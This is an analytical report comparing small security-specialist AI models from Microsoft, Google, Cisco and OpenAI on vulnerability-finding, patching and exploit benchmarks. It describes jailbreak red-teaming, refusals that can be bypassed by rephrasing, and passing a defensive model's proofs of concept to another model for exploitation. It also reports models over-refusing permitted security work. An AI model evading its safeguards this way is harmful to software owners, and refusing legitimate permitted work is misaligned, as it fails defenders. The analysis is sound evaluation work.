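Google and Microsoft describe what went into their models but omit most of the quantities, while developers of open models often disclose more. Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, has described how it trained an open-weight security model with 8 billion parameters. It started with a base model that had not yet been trained to answer questions, so that the model would learn from the outset to write out its reasoning before answering. It then fine-tuned the model on more than two million synthetic examples that an agent had generated with the help of Google's Gemini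 2.5 Flash. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked.

One cheap general model thus supplied most of the training examples for a much smaller specialist. This makes the method easy for both attackers and defenders to copy.

Cisco also has a newer range of small security models, Antares. ITPro's *Microsoft unveils cut-price AI for security with latest in-house model launch* reports that Cisco designed it to run at a "fraction of the compute" of frontier security models.

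Alibaba's security laboratory presents XekRung as a frontier model, not a small one, but trained it in a similar way. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes continuing the model's original training, in which it predicts the next token, on security material before supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The laboratory too relied heavily on synthetic security data, and built several systems to generate it.

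Academic researchers tested whether reasoning matters by training a small model to reason about flaws in Python, C and C++. The model also detected flaws in Java and types of flaw that were absent from its training, while models without the reasoning training did not generalise in this way. The researchers found that longer reasoning and repeated tries were unnecessary for their detection tasks, whereas Google has CodeMender call its small model up to five times. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since repetition should help less when a model judges a short piece of code than when it has to choose where to look in a large program.

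### One codebase, step by step

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes how MDASH examines a program using more than 100 agents, each with its own instructions, tools and rule for when to stop. One flaw MDASH found, CVE-2026-33824, was in the Windows service that sets up keys for encrypted connections. The service copied a record containing the address of a block of memory but did not copy the block itself, so two parts of the program later released the same block. An outsider without an account could use this flaw to run code with high privileges.

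**Preparation.** MDASH reads and indexes the source code. It studies past changes to work out where outside input enters the program and what an attacker might want. It also builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Later agents rely on this map to judge whether network input can reach a suspicious line.

**Scan and hypothesis.** Agents called auditors examine likely code paths and record suspected flaws and the evidence for them. The Windows flaw involved six files, so an auditor looking at any one of them would have missed it. The best clue was in another file, which performed the same operation correctly. Microsoft builds its auditors to make such comparisons.

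**Validation.** A second group of agents, the debaters, argue for and against each suspicion: can an attacker reach this code, and would it do any harm? A finding that survives is more likely to be real. Suppose one suspicion in ten is correct, and a debater fails to refute 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the mistaken ones (the numbers are invented). A surviving suspicion then has a probability of being correct of

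(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

A second, independent debater with the same record raises this to 69%, but together the two discard 19% of the real flaws. Two debaters running on the same model are also unlikely to be independent. Microsoft uses a different leading model as a check and gives much of the high-volume debating to cheaper models.

Several agents may describe the same fault in different words, so MDASH merges duplicate findings, such as those that a single patch would fix.

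**Proof.** Where the type of flaw allows it, MDASH writes an input that should trigger the flaw and runs it. Specialists can add plugins with knowledge that the models lack. For example, Microsoft wrote a plugin for the Windows component that manages log files. It contains enough information about the file format to build a valid log that tests a suspected flaw.

Google's CodeMender follows a similar sequence, but fewer details have been published. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes how the agent scans a repository, then builds exploit code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls. The agent writes a patch only after these steps.

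CodeMender tests its fix and has a language model judge whether the change would disrupt the program's existing functions. The developer must review and approve the altered lines before they enter the codebase. MDASH sends its confirmed findings to tools programmers already use. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* describes alerts that appear beside a proposed change on GitHub and checks that can delay a release in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for building software.

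Within MDASH, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash can take on discovery, validation and patching alike.

### Where the process fails

In June 2026, before the small model arrived, an improved MDASH failed on 52 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. Microsoft traced each failure to a stage:

| Stage | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | The agents did not identify the intended flaw |
| Validation | 10 | The debaters rejected a real flaw |
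| Proof | 34 | The agents could not produce a working proof of concept |

Proving a flaw was the hardest part, partly because some programs accept only complex files, such as fonts, PDFs or video. The input has to be valid enough for the program to open it and still trigger the fault. In other cases the agents ran out of time, or crashed their own copy of the program but not the benchmark's. Microsoft reports that proof is also the main bottleneck in real use. But CyberGym gives the agents a short description of each flaw in advance, which they would not have in a real search, so the scan is likely to miss a larger share of flaws outside the benchmark.

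One rejected finding shows how a weakness in one stage can cause a failure in the next. The scan found a real case of a program using memory after releasing it, but described it only as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The debaters found no concrete way for that to happen and rejected the finding. When Microsoft tried again with newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the line and the function that released the memory, which the validation stage could then check.

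MDASH solved 19 of the 52 failed tasks when newer OpenAI models did the search and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proofs. It solved 21 when GPT-5.5 replaced Opus, and 23 when GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive specialist, wrote the proofs. The difference of two tasks between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber is too small to draw much of a conclusion about the value of OpenAI's security training.

Microsoft's slogan is that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input," and its results broadly support this. Microsoft's model card reports that replacing 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash raised the CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%. But the 88.4% score was from May. By June, the rebuilt harness had reached 96.5% with the same models as in May, on a measure that counts any crash. The 95.95% score uses that measure too. The small model therefore seems to have left the score about the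 same while halving the cost.

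## How well do small specialists find and fix flaws?

Google's and Microsoft's small security models now score about as well as the largest general models on the benchmarks the two companies quote most often. Most of these scores come from CyberGym or its successor, CyberGym-E2E, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created with colleagues elsewhere. However, the scores usually measure a whole system rather than the model alone, and the companies ran nearly all of the tests themselves.

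### Reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by Google's OSS-Fuzz and already repaired. For each flaw, an agent gets the source code from before the repair, a working copy of the program, and a short description of roughly where the flaw is and what causes it. The agent has to write a proof of concept, which here means an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. It can try an input, see whether the program crashes, and revise the input.

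Because the agent is given a description of the flaw, it is reproducing the flaw more than discovering it. This is still hard work, taking human experts about five hours per vulnerability when they start from a public report, according to an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite. In their own tests, GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the highest success rate, 22.0%, compared with 7.7% without it. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned for ordinary programming solved 2.0% at most, so skill at fixing everyday bugs did not carry over to security by itself.

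CyberGym also has two easier levels and a harder one, Level 0, where the agent gets no description of the flaw. Companies mostly publish results for the standard setting, Level 1. The security firm depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that they should stop publishing Level 1 results. Claude Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%. depthfirst found that some of its own failures were caused by problems in the benchmark, such as a mismatch between the description, the patch and the expected crash. A rise from 90% to 95% may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work.

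### Three scores for one system

The 95.95% that Microsoft's model card reports for MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash belongs to a harness that also calls GPT-5.4 for the hardest tasks. In August 2026, Suleyman and Gallot added a note explaining that the score also depends on what counts as a success:

- **Any crash, 96%.** The input crashes the program, whether through the flaw in the description or another one.
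- **Any of several inputs, 90.4%.** MDASH may submit several inputs, and at least one has to trigger the intended flaw.
- **Final submission, 86.3%.** MDASH has to choose one input, and that input has to trigger the intended flaw.

The first two figures differ by about 84 of the 1,507 tasks, in which MDASH crashed the program only through a different flaw. In about 60 more tasks, MDASH either had the right input but chose another, or got no credit because Microsoft filtered out doubtful crashes.

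Crashes caused by unintended flaws can be useful in practice. Wang and colleagues found 10 zero-days and 17 incomplete patches among inputs that had crashed repaired programs. But the any-crash score is a poor basis for comparing products. Microsoft's launch chart compared its any-crash score of 95.95% with four rivals' scores of 83.2% to 85.6%, a lead of at least 10 points. The rivals' scores probably follow the original rule, which requires the intended flaw. Using Microsoft's score under that rule, 86.3%, the lead shrinks to between one and three points. With this many tasks, a score near 86% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from chance alone, so a one-point lead is close to a tie.

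The same problem affects comparisons between systems and single models. Wang, Shi and colleagues keep a leaderboard on which a system could make several attempts at each task and needed only one success. The security company TrendAI listed the leaders in August 2026, with its own system first at 97.0%, MDASH at 91.0%, and the single models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 at about 84%. TrendAI, which sells engineering of this kind, attributed the differences near the top entirely to engineering, since the leading systems use the same frontier models. The harness probably does matter a great deal, but some of the gap between 84% and 91% may come from extra attempts, because MDASH lost four points when it had to settle on one answer.

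*Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Google's newer small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, scored 86.2%, level with MDASH's strictest score and slightly above the large single models. For the previous version, Popa and Flynn compared Google's system, which called the small model up to five times per report, with other companies' self-reported scores. Each company used its own harness and budget. Such a comparison can show that a cheap system matches expensive ones, but any of these differences could explain a two-point lead.

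### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on its own

Microsoft also tested its first small model outside MDASH, in a lightweight harness that gives the model a command line and little else. The results look much weaker:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Threat intelligence | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Malware analysis | 0.33 |
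| CRSBench | The full process of a cyber reasoning system | 0.651 |

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds and repairs flaws without human help. Several of MDASH's developers built one before joining Microsoft, as members of the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. CRSBench is therefore the closest of these tests to the model's intended work, and the model did best on it.

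The gap between these scores and 95.95% can't be credited to the harness alone, because the tasks are different too. CVEBench covers web applications, which CyberGym leaves out. Wang and colleagues count only 40 tasks in CVEBench, so each one is worth 2.5 points. The tasks also require attacks, which Microsoft trained the model to avoid. Microsoft ran these tests on the release version, which includes that safety training, and describes it as deliberately cautious when a request is ambiguous, so some of the failures may be refusals.

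The model card has no CyberGym score for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone and no scores for other models in the same simple harness. The most useful experiment would be to replace MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in MDASH with an equally cheap general model. If the score stayed the same, Microsoft's security training would have added little to what any good small model can do.

### Finding the flaw without a description

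*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program with a known flaw and the tools to build the program, but no description of the flaw. The agent has to find a flaw, write a proof of concept and patch the code. The benchmark has 920 tasks from 139 projects. The typical program has about 613,000 lines of code, and the typical correct patch changes seven lines.

The grader checks three things in order: the agent's input must crash the program, the agent's patch must stop that crash, and the patched program must pass the project developers' own tests. An agent that passes all three checks succeeds, even if it found a different flaw from the one the researchers had in mind. The grader also checks whether the patch stops the original crash, but this doesn't affect the result.

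In a separate, easier setting, the agent starts with the crashing input and a report of where the program crashed, and only has to write the patch. Shi and colleagues gave each agent 90 minutes and $10 per task, and ran the expensive Claude Opus 4.6 a second time without the cost limit:

| Model | Patch only | Own input crashes program | Full task | Original flaw fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
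| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Nearly all of the difficulty lies in finding and proving a flaw. Once GPT-5.4 had a working crash, it completed the rest of the task 97% of the time. This is encouraging for small models that specialise in finding flaws, but it also means that a good patching score is weak evidence that a model can find them.

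The last column helps show what a scan can miss. GPT-5.4 found and fixed some flaw in two thirds of the programs, but did so for the flaw that the researchers knew about in fewer than a quarter. A company whose scan finds a real vulnerability has no reason to think that it is the only one or the most serious.

Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of the harness. In an earlier round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of 615 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. OpenHands tended to load whole files, which used up the budget, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. Comparing two models in different harnesses could therefore easily put the weaker one ahead.

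### A tie with GPT-6 Astra

Microsoft makes its boldest comparison on CyberGym-E2E. TrustList gives the company's figures as 92.3% for MAI Cyber 2 Flash and 91.5% for the larger GPT-6 Astra. Both are far above GPT-5.4's 65.9%, but the budgets and harnesses also differ, so the increase does not measure progress in the models alone.

Microsoft excluded 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with the small model's training data, and reported results on the other 813. The lead of 0.8 points therefore amounts to six or seven tasks. If the two results varied independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so the two models tied. GPT-6 Astra also had half the reasoning budget, and might well have won with a full one. A tie at less than 2% of the price would still be a remarkable result for a customer who cares about cost.

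Microsoft was right to leave out the 92 tasks and to disclose that it did, but the filter may not remove all of the advantage. CyberGym-E2E averages nearly seven flaws per project. A model trained on one flaw in an image library may have learned how the library reads its files, which would help it find other flaws there that never appeared in training.

General models could also have an advantage if they remember published flaws. Shi and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's results on flaws made public before and after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19.4% of the older tasks and 18.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant but is large enough that memory may still have helped. Neither result covers a specialist deliberately trained on old security flaws. For such a model, the best evidence comes from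 flaws still unpublished at the time of the test.

### Flaws that were not yet public

Google has the most evidence of this kind. In its test on Chrome's V8 engine, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 issues, including ten that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor the general 3.5 Flash found. The general model found 47 issues, of which at most 45 could be among the specialist's 55, so it found at least two that the specialist missed. The security training seems to have changed which flaws the model finds as well as how many.

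Nobody knows how many flaws V8 contains, so the test cannot measure what share of them any model found. Popa and Flynn also do not say how many reports were wrong. CyberGym does not measure false alarms either, because all its programs contain a flaw and the agent never has to decide that code is clean. depthfirst wants future benchmarks to count false alarms per confirmed flaw. That number may matter more than the success rate to a customer who plans to scan everything.

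Google's test on Chrome's commits also used undisclosed vulnerabilities, which neither its own models nor its rivals' could have seen in training. Popa and Flynn report that the specialist did significantly better than the general 3.5 Flash with a single attempt per task. Because of the single attempt, this test is more informative about the model than the CyberGym result, for which Google's system could use five calls. Google's Big Sleep team, which looks for vulnerabilities with AI, built a third test from hard and critical flaws in programs such as Chrome and Safari. The specialist, again with one attempt, clearly beat both 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. The team worked independently of the model's developers, but it is also part of Google.

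These results are good evidence that Google's specialist is better than the general model it came from. They are weaker evidence that it can compete with the best large models, because Google left out the newer rivals that refused the commit-scanning task. A refusal matters to a customer who cannot get around it, but it does not show how well the model would have done the task.

MDASH found flaws in Windows and Azure, whose source code is private, so general models have not trained on that code and could not have remembered the flaws. But Microsoft published those finds in May 2026, more than two months before it announced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and they are evidence for the harness and its large models rather than for that model.

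Plumb reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber found a vulnerability that had been in Chrome for 13 years, and that a Google cloud team used it to find a critical flaw in less than two hours, work that Google says normally takes months. These cases show that the model can find serious flaws that people have missed, but we can't tell from them how many scans found nothing.

### Repairs

3.8 Flash Cyber scored 47.2% on CWE-Bench, a test of patching, about the same as a competing model's 47.8%. It compared better on Google's own code, where, according to Plumb, it produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as commercial models that are much larger.

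The model's win by a factor of 2.6 on its maker's software is odd, given that it tied on a public benchmark. Google may have adapted the model and CodeMender to Chrome, whose code and history it knows better than anyone. Some rivals may also have refused part of the work, as they did in the earlier commit test. The ratio is hard to interpret without the totals, since 26 correct patches against 10 would mean something very different out of 30 flaws than out of 300. For a company with ordinary code, the CWE-Bench result is probably the safer guide.

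The cloud security company Wiz tested the model on an internal benchmark for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The model's recall, the share of real vulnerabilities it found, was 7.5% to 9.7% higher than that of leading frontier models, at 2.3 to 5.2 times lower cost. Google bought Wiz earlier in 2026, so the test was not independent. Still, the saving is smaller than the hundredfold difference in Microsoft's price list, and it was measured on work that resembles what customers do.

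A high patching score can also include poor repairs. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of successful patches were shallow. In these cases, the agent had added a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying fault, and the patch still passed every automatic test.

### Tests by outsiders

The most useful outside comparison is *CyberBench* (2026, updated on 5 November), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI. It runs every model in the same simple harness, on flaws that OSS-Fuzz recorded after the period CyberGym covers. In 60 tasks, the model must crash a program without a description of the flaw. In another 56, it gets a crashing input and must repair the code. Vals AI then runs the repaired program on hidden inputs and checks that it behaves like the maintainers' fixed version, which is stricter than checking that the crash has gone.

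The list contains no small security specialist, presumably because Google and Microsoft restrict access to theirs. But it does contain cheap general models, and they do surprisingly well:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder (highest score) | 80.36% | $3.66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.86% | $5.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.25% | $0.13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.36% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with verified access | 74.58% | $4.17 |
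| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.69% | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.36% | $2.85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.75% | $1.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.07% | $1.84 |

With so few tasks, each of the scores near the top has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the first six models in the table are hard to tell apart by score, but their costs clearly differ. GPT-6 Luna did about as well as Gemini 4 Argon at a fortieth of the cost. This is better evidence for small models than anything Google or Microsoft has published, since Vals AI was not selling any of the models it tested. It also weakens the argument for specialists. If a cheap general model can come this close to the best large ones, a developer has to show that security training adds something more.

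The low scores at the bottom of the table come instead from refusals, which Vals AI counts as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 19 points when it ran with the access that Anthropic gives to verified security users. GPT-6 Astra's score of 41.07% also suggests refusals. The overall score appears to be the average of the two parts, and Astra would get exactly 41.07% by repairing 46 of the 56 programs and crashing none. The same model scored 91.5% in Microsoft's test, so it almost certainly has the ability and refused to use it here.

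Gemini 3.8 Flash, the public counterpart of Google's specialist, fits the same pattern. Its score is about 43.8%, which is what it would get with 49 of 56 repairs (87.5%), an excellent result, and zero on crashes. Google gives the specialist, 3.8 Flash Cyber, looser safeguards, so it might do much better on this list even if its extra training had added no skill.

Governments can avoid the problem of refusals by testing large models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with OpenAI's models for *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That test used a simulated attack on a network, which requires a different skill, but the same arrangement would allow a fair comparison of how well small specialists and large models find flaws.

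### Small and large models on the same budget

Vals AI reports what each model spent but does not give them all the same amount. Shi and colleagues came closer to a test on equal budgets. They set limits from $1 to $10 per task and counted how often each model completed the full task. Two of the models came from the same company and ran in the same harness, but one cost less per token:

| Budget per task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (cheaper) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
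|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| $2 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| $5 | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| $10 | 10.6% | 19.2% |

Sonnet, the cheaper model, scored higher than Opus on budgets below $5, because Opus ran out of budget before it could finish. The two were level at $5. Above that, Sonnet hardly improved, while Opus nearly doubled its score and went on to reach 34.1% with no cost limit. The better choice between these two models therefore depended on the budget, and no amount of extra money would have let Sonnet catch up in a single run.

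A failed task can be started again, as Google does when CodeMender calls its small model several times. But Shi and colleagues report that tasks which failed once overwhelmingly failed again, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. When they gave the agent a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, a second attempt raised Opus from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet from 10.6% to 15.4%. A harness that gives a small model this kind of feedback should therefore improve its results more than one that only calls it more often.

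Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and neither is as small as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The cheap models on Vals AI's list have since scored far higher than Sonnet, so the point at which spending more stops helping has probably moved a long way. To find where that point is now for a small specialist, someone outside Google and Microsoft would have to test one against a large model on new flaws, with the same harness and budget and with refusals switched off for both.

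## Can a model be trained to defend but not to attack?

The ideal security model would be good at finding and repairing flaws but useless for breaking into anything. A developer could offer it to everyone, since criminals would gain little from it. Microsoft has tried to build something like this. It writes in the model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash that it trained the model to do defensive work such as patching, "and not to carry out offensive cyber tasks such as deploying malware". Popa and Flynn make a more modest claim, that Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to "find, validate, and patch" vulnerabilities, and they don't list exploiting them among those tasks.

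A model may be harmless because it lacks an ability or because it refuses to use one it has. Refusal is less secure because an attacker may be able to persuade the model to comply, which wouldn't work if the model lacked the ability. Microsoft trained its model to forget only material unrelated to cyber defence, such as content that could help someone develop weapons or endanger children. For attacks on computers, the company relied on teaching the model not to carry them out.

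Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, then tested whether people could get around this training. It built an automated system that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, in which someone tries over several messages to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Security experts also tested the model by hand, and an outside assessor found no critical-severity problems. Microsoft does not report how often the jailbreaks worked, so it is hard to judge how easily the refusals can be bypassed.

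### Zero on ExploitGym

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests exploit writing. This result is the best evidence that a model can be useful for defence without being much use for attack.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each one, an AI agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to turn the proof of concept into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. It then has to submit a secret value, hidden in the system, that only code with those privileges can read. A second AI agent reviews the attempt to check that it used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

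The researchers allowed two hours per task. They ran the models with safeguards disabled, and for their main results they also switched off the standard defences of the programs under attack:

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 70 |
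| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 118 |

These results make Microsoft's score of zero much less surprising. Four large general models solved fewer than 2% of the tasks, and three of them solved none in the Linux kernel. When GPT-5.5 solved a task, it needed 50 minutes and 257 calls on average. A model that uses 5 billion parameters per token, in a harness that offers little more than a command line, could easily score zero even if it had not been trained to avoid attacks.

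MAI-Cyber-1-Flash does seem weaker than even the lowest model in the table. If it had the same chance of success per task as GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it would fail all 898 tasks only about 2% of the time. If it could solve one task in a thousand, it would fail them all about 41% of the time. This assumes that Microsoft ran the whole benchmark under similar conditions. If Microsoft left the programs' defences on, the tasks were harder and the zero is even weaker evidence of low ability.

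Refusals could also explain the result. Microsoft tested the release version, which included safety training, while Wang and colleagues took steps to disable safeguards. Even in their tests, refusals may have lowered one model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older model. It probably declined many of the tasks or gave up early, since it is unlikely to have been so much worse at writing exploits.

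But MAI-Cyber-1-Flash does not refuse every attack. Although Microsoft trained it not to do offensive work, it completed nearly a third of the tasks (0.314) on CVEBench, which involve exploiting flaws in web applications. Such attacks often require less of the precise reasoning about memory that ExploitGym tests. The model therefore most likely scored zero on ExploitGym because it is too small for that kind of exploit, though refusals may also have removed the few successes it would have had.

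Microsoft could settle much of this by publishing how many of the attempts ended in a refusal. It could also run MAI-Code-1-Flash, the coding model it made the specialist from, on the same tasks. If the coding model scored zero too, Microsoft's attempt to keep the specialist from attacking would not explain the specialist's score.

### From a crash to an exploit

Models are still better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, where the agent only has to crash the program. ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come mainly from the same collection of flaws, but it wrote exploits for only 21% of them, even though it was given an input that already crashed the program. GPT-5.4 found, proved and patched a flaw in about two thirds of the programs in CyberGym-E2E but exploited only 7% of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym.

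Training could preserve some of this gap. A developer can reward a small specialist model for crashing a flawed program and for writing a patch that stops the crash, without rewarding it for the last offensive step, which is taking control of the program.

Training a model to stop at a proof of concept gives limited protection, because an attacker can pass the proof of concept to a second model. Agents start each ExploitGym task with a proof of concept like those a defensive model produces, and GPT-5.5 turned 13% of them into exploits across the whole benchmark. At that rate, an attacker who collected 100 proofs of concept from the defensive model would get about 13 exploits. The real number would probably be lower, since GPT-5.5 got that result with the programs' defences off, but an attacker needs only one exploit that works.

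Patches also help attackers. ExploitGym includes each flaw's patch as an optional hint because the patch reveals the root cause, and withholds it by default to keep the test realistic. A defensive model that has written a correct patch has therefore worked out something that would help an attacker write the exploit.

A developer could go further and train a model to describe suspected flaws without proving them. This would make the model less useful to attackers, but customers would have to sort real flaws from false alarms by hand, which can cost far more than running the model. Validating flaws is what makes a cheap scanner worth using, but it is also where defensive and offensive skills are hardest to separate.

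Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber was fine-tuned for defence, yet it wrote a fully reliable exploit in Google's own test. This is the clearest evidence against a clean split between defensive and offensive ability. Popa and Flynn report that the exploit got past defences including address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory. ExploitGym includes this among the protections that can be switched on to make its tasks harder.

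Google's one exploit shows that a low price and defensive training do not guarantee that a model is weak at attack. It does not show how often the model succeeds, and Google chose which result to publish. Microsoft's result of zero is compatible with Google's exploit, because the two models started from different general models and had different safety training. A customer or regulator would therefore have to test each specialist separately.

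### Microsoft's second model

TrustList reports Microsoft's own figures for the newer MAI Cyber 2 Flash on WebExploitBench, which, as its name suggests, tests attacks on web software. The model scored 40.4%, while another security model with the same reasoning budget scored 38.4%. TrustList does not name the other model, but it is probably OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. If so, Microsoft's low-cost specialist did slightly better at attacking web software than a full-size model that OpenAI trained partly for exploitation.

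The two-point lead could be due to chance. If the benchmark had 500 tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and with fewer tasks the error would be larger. But even a tie would be hard to reconcile with a model that can only defend. Microsoft presented the first version as trained to avoid offensive tasks, and less than four months later it was promoting the second with an exploitation score.

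Microsoft has a reasonable defence of this. A scanner that can confirm a web flaw by exploiting it produces fewer false alarms, and Microsoft sells the model only inside its own security products, where the harness controls what the model is asked to do. The protection therefore comes from controlling how customers use the model rather than from limiting what the model can do.

### Why defenders want attack skills

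Most of a defender's work requires no exploits, but some of it is hard to do without them. Shao describes researchers testing a server's defences by trying to break in, which shows them what an attacker could do with a flaw. Wang and colleagues add that exploits help people judge how severe a flaw is, decide which patches to write first and check whether a protective measure works. PHP2Shell, for instance, became a top priority only after someone showed it was exploitable.

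Refusals can also hinder much more routine work. In an example OpenAI published, a user asked for a proof of concept for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The user wanted to check that a fix worked in an environment they had permission to test. The default version of GPT-5.5 flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and gave instructions for applying for trusted access. An administrator who gets this answer has to write the test by hand, use another model or trust that the fix works.

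The refusals were even broader when Google tested rival models on Chrome's commits, because the task was only to look for flaws in new code. A filter strict enough to stop attackers from searching for vulnerabilities will also stop some of the software's maintainers.

Refusals are a bigger problem when a job takes several steps. Suppose a penetration tester needs answers to five sensitive requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, its permissive specialist from June, complied with 57.3% of the requests in its test of advanced security work. If refusals were independent, the model would complete all five requests only 6% of the time. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% and would complete all five 77% of the time. The real rates are probably higher, because a model that accepts the first request will often accept the next, and a tester can rephrase a question. Even so, GPT-5.5-Cyber could have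 been exasperating for the professionals it was built for, and OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers complained of persistent refusals.

Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. His statement appears in OpenAI's own launch announcement. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from greater skill or greater willingness to help, though both matter to users.

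### OpenAI's opposite choice

OpenAI accepted that its specialist models would be able to attack. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days, chain exploits together, and refuse less. In one example OpenAI published, a user asked for a tool to bypass the protection on passwords stored on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model underlying GPT-5.6-Cyber, also refused, both with and without its outer filters.

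The extra training increased the model's willingness more than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding zero-days and judging their severity correctly. It did worse on an internal test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench, where the agent must develop a flaw in V8 into a full exploit. OpenAI considers this test harder than ExploitGym because more of the browser's defences stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. Sol got the best results and used fewer tokens under the standard limit of 300 turns (steps in the agent's work), but GPT-5.6-Cyber came closer when the limit was 600.

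The specialist tends to reason at greater length than Sol, which may explain part of this pattern, because it would reach a turn limit sooner and gain more when the limit is raised. Some of its lead on ExploitGym could also come from doing more work on each task rather than from greater skill, which matters to customers who pay by the token.

The ExploitBench result also shows a weakness in refusals. The Daybreak Blue version of Sol refused 98% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's refusal test, yet it was the best of the models at writing browser exploits in ExploitBench, so it must have accepted those tasks. Whether the model refuses therefore depends heavily on how a request looks, which an attacker can change.

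OpenAI's next specialist, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Some earlier scores can't be compared with these, because the test's set-up makes a large difference. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives June scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for the general GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, despite its lower score, beat GPT-5.5-Cyber when both ran in a new, more tightly isolated version of the test. GPT-5.5's June score is also nearly twice the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured.

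It is also unclear how much GPT-6 Cyber gained from specialised training. OpenAI says the model, a version of GPT-6 Astra, beats Astra on most security tasks. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the AI security lab Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

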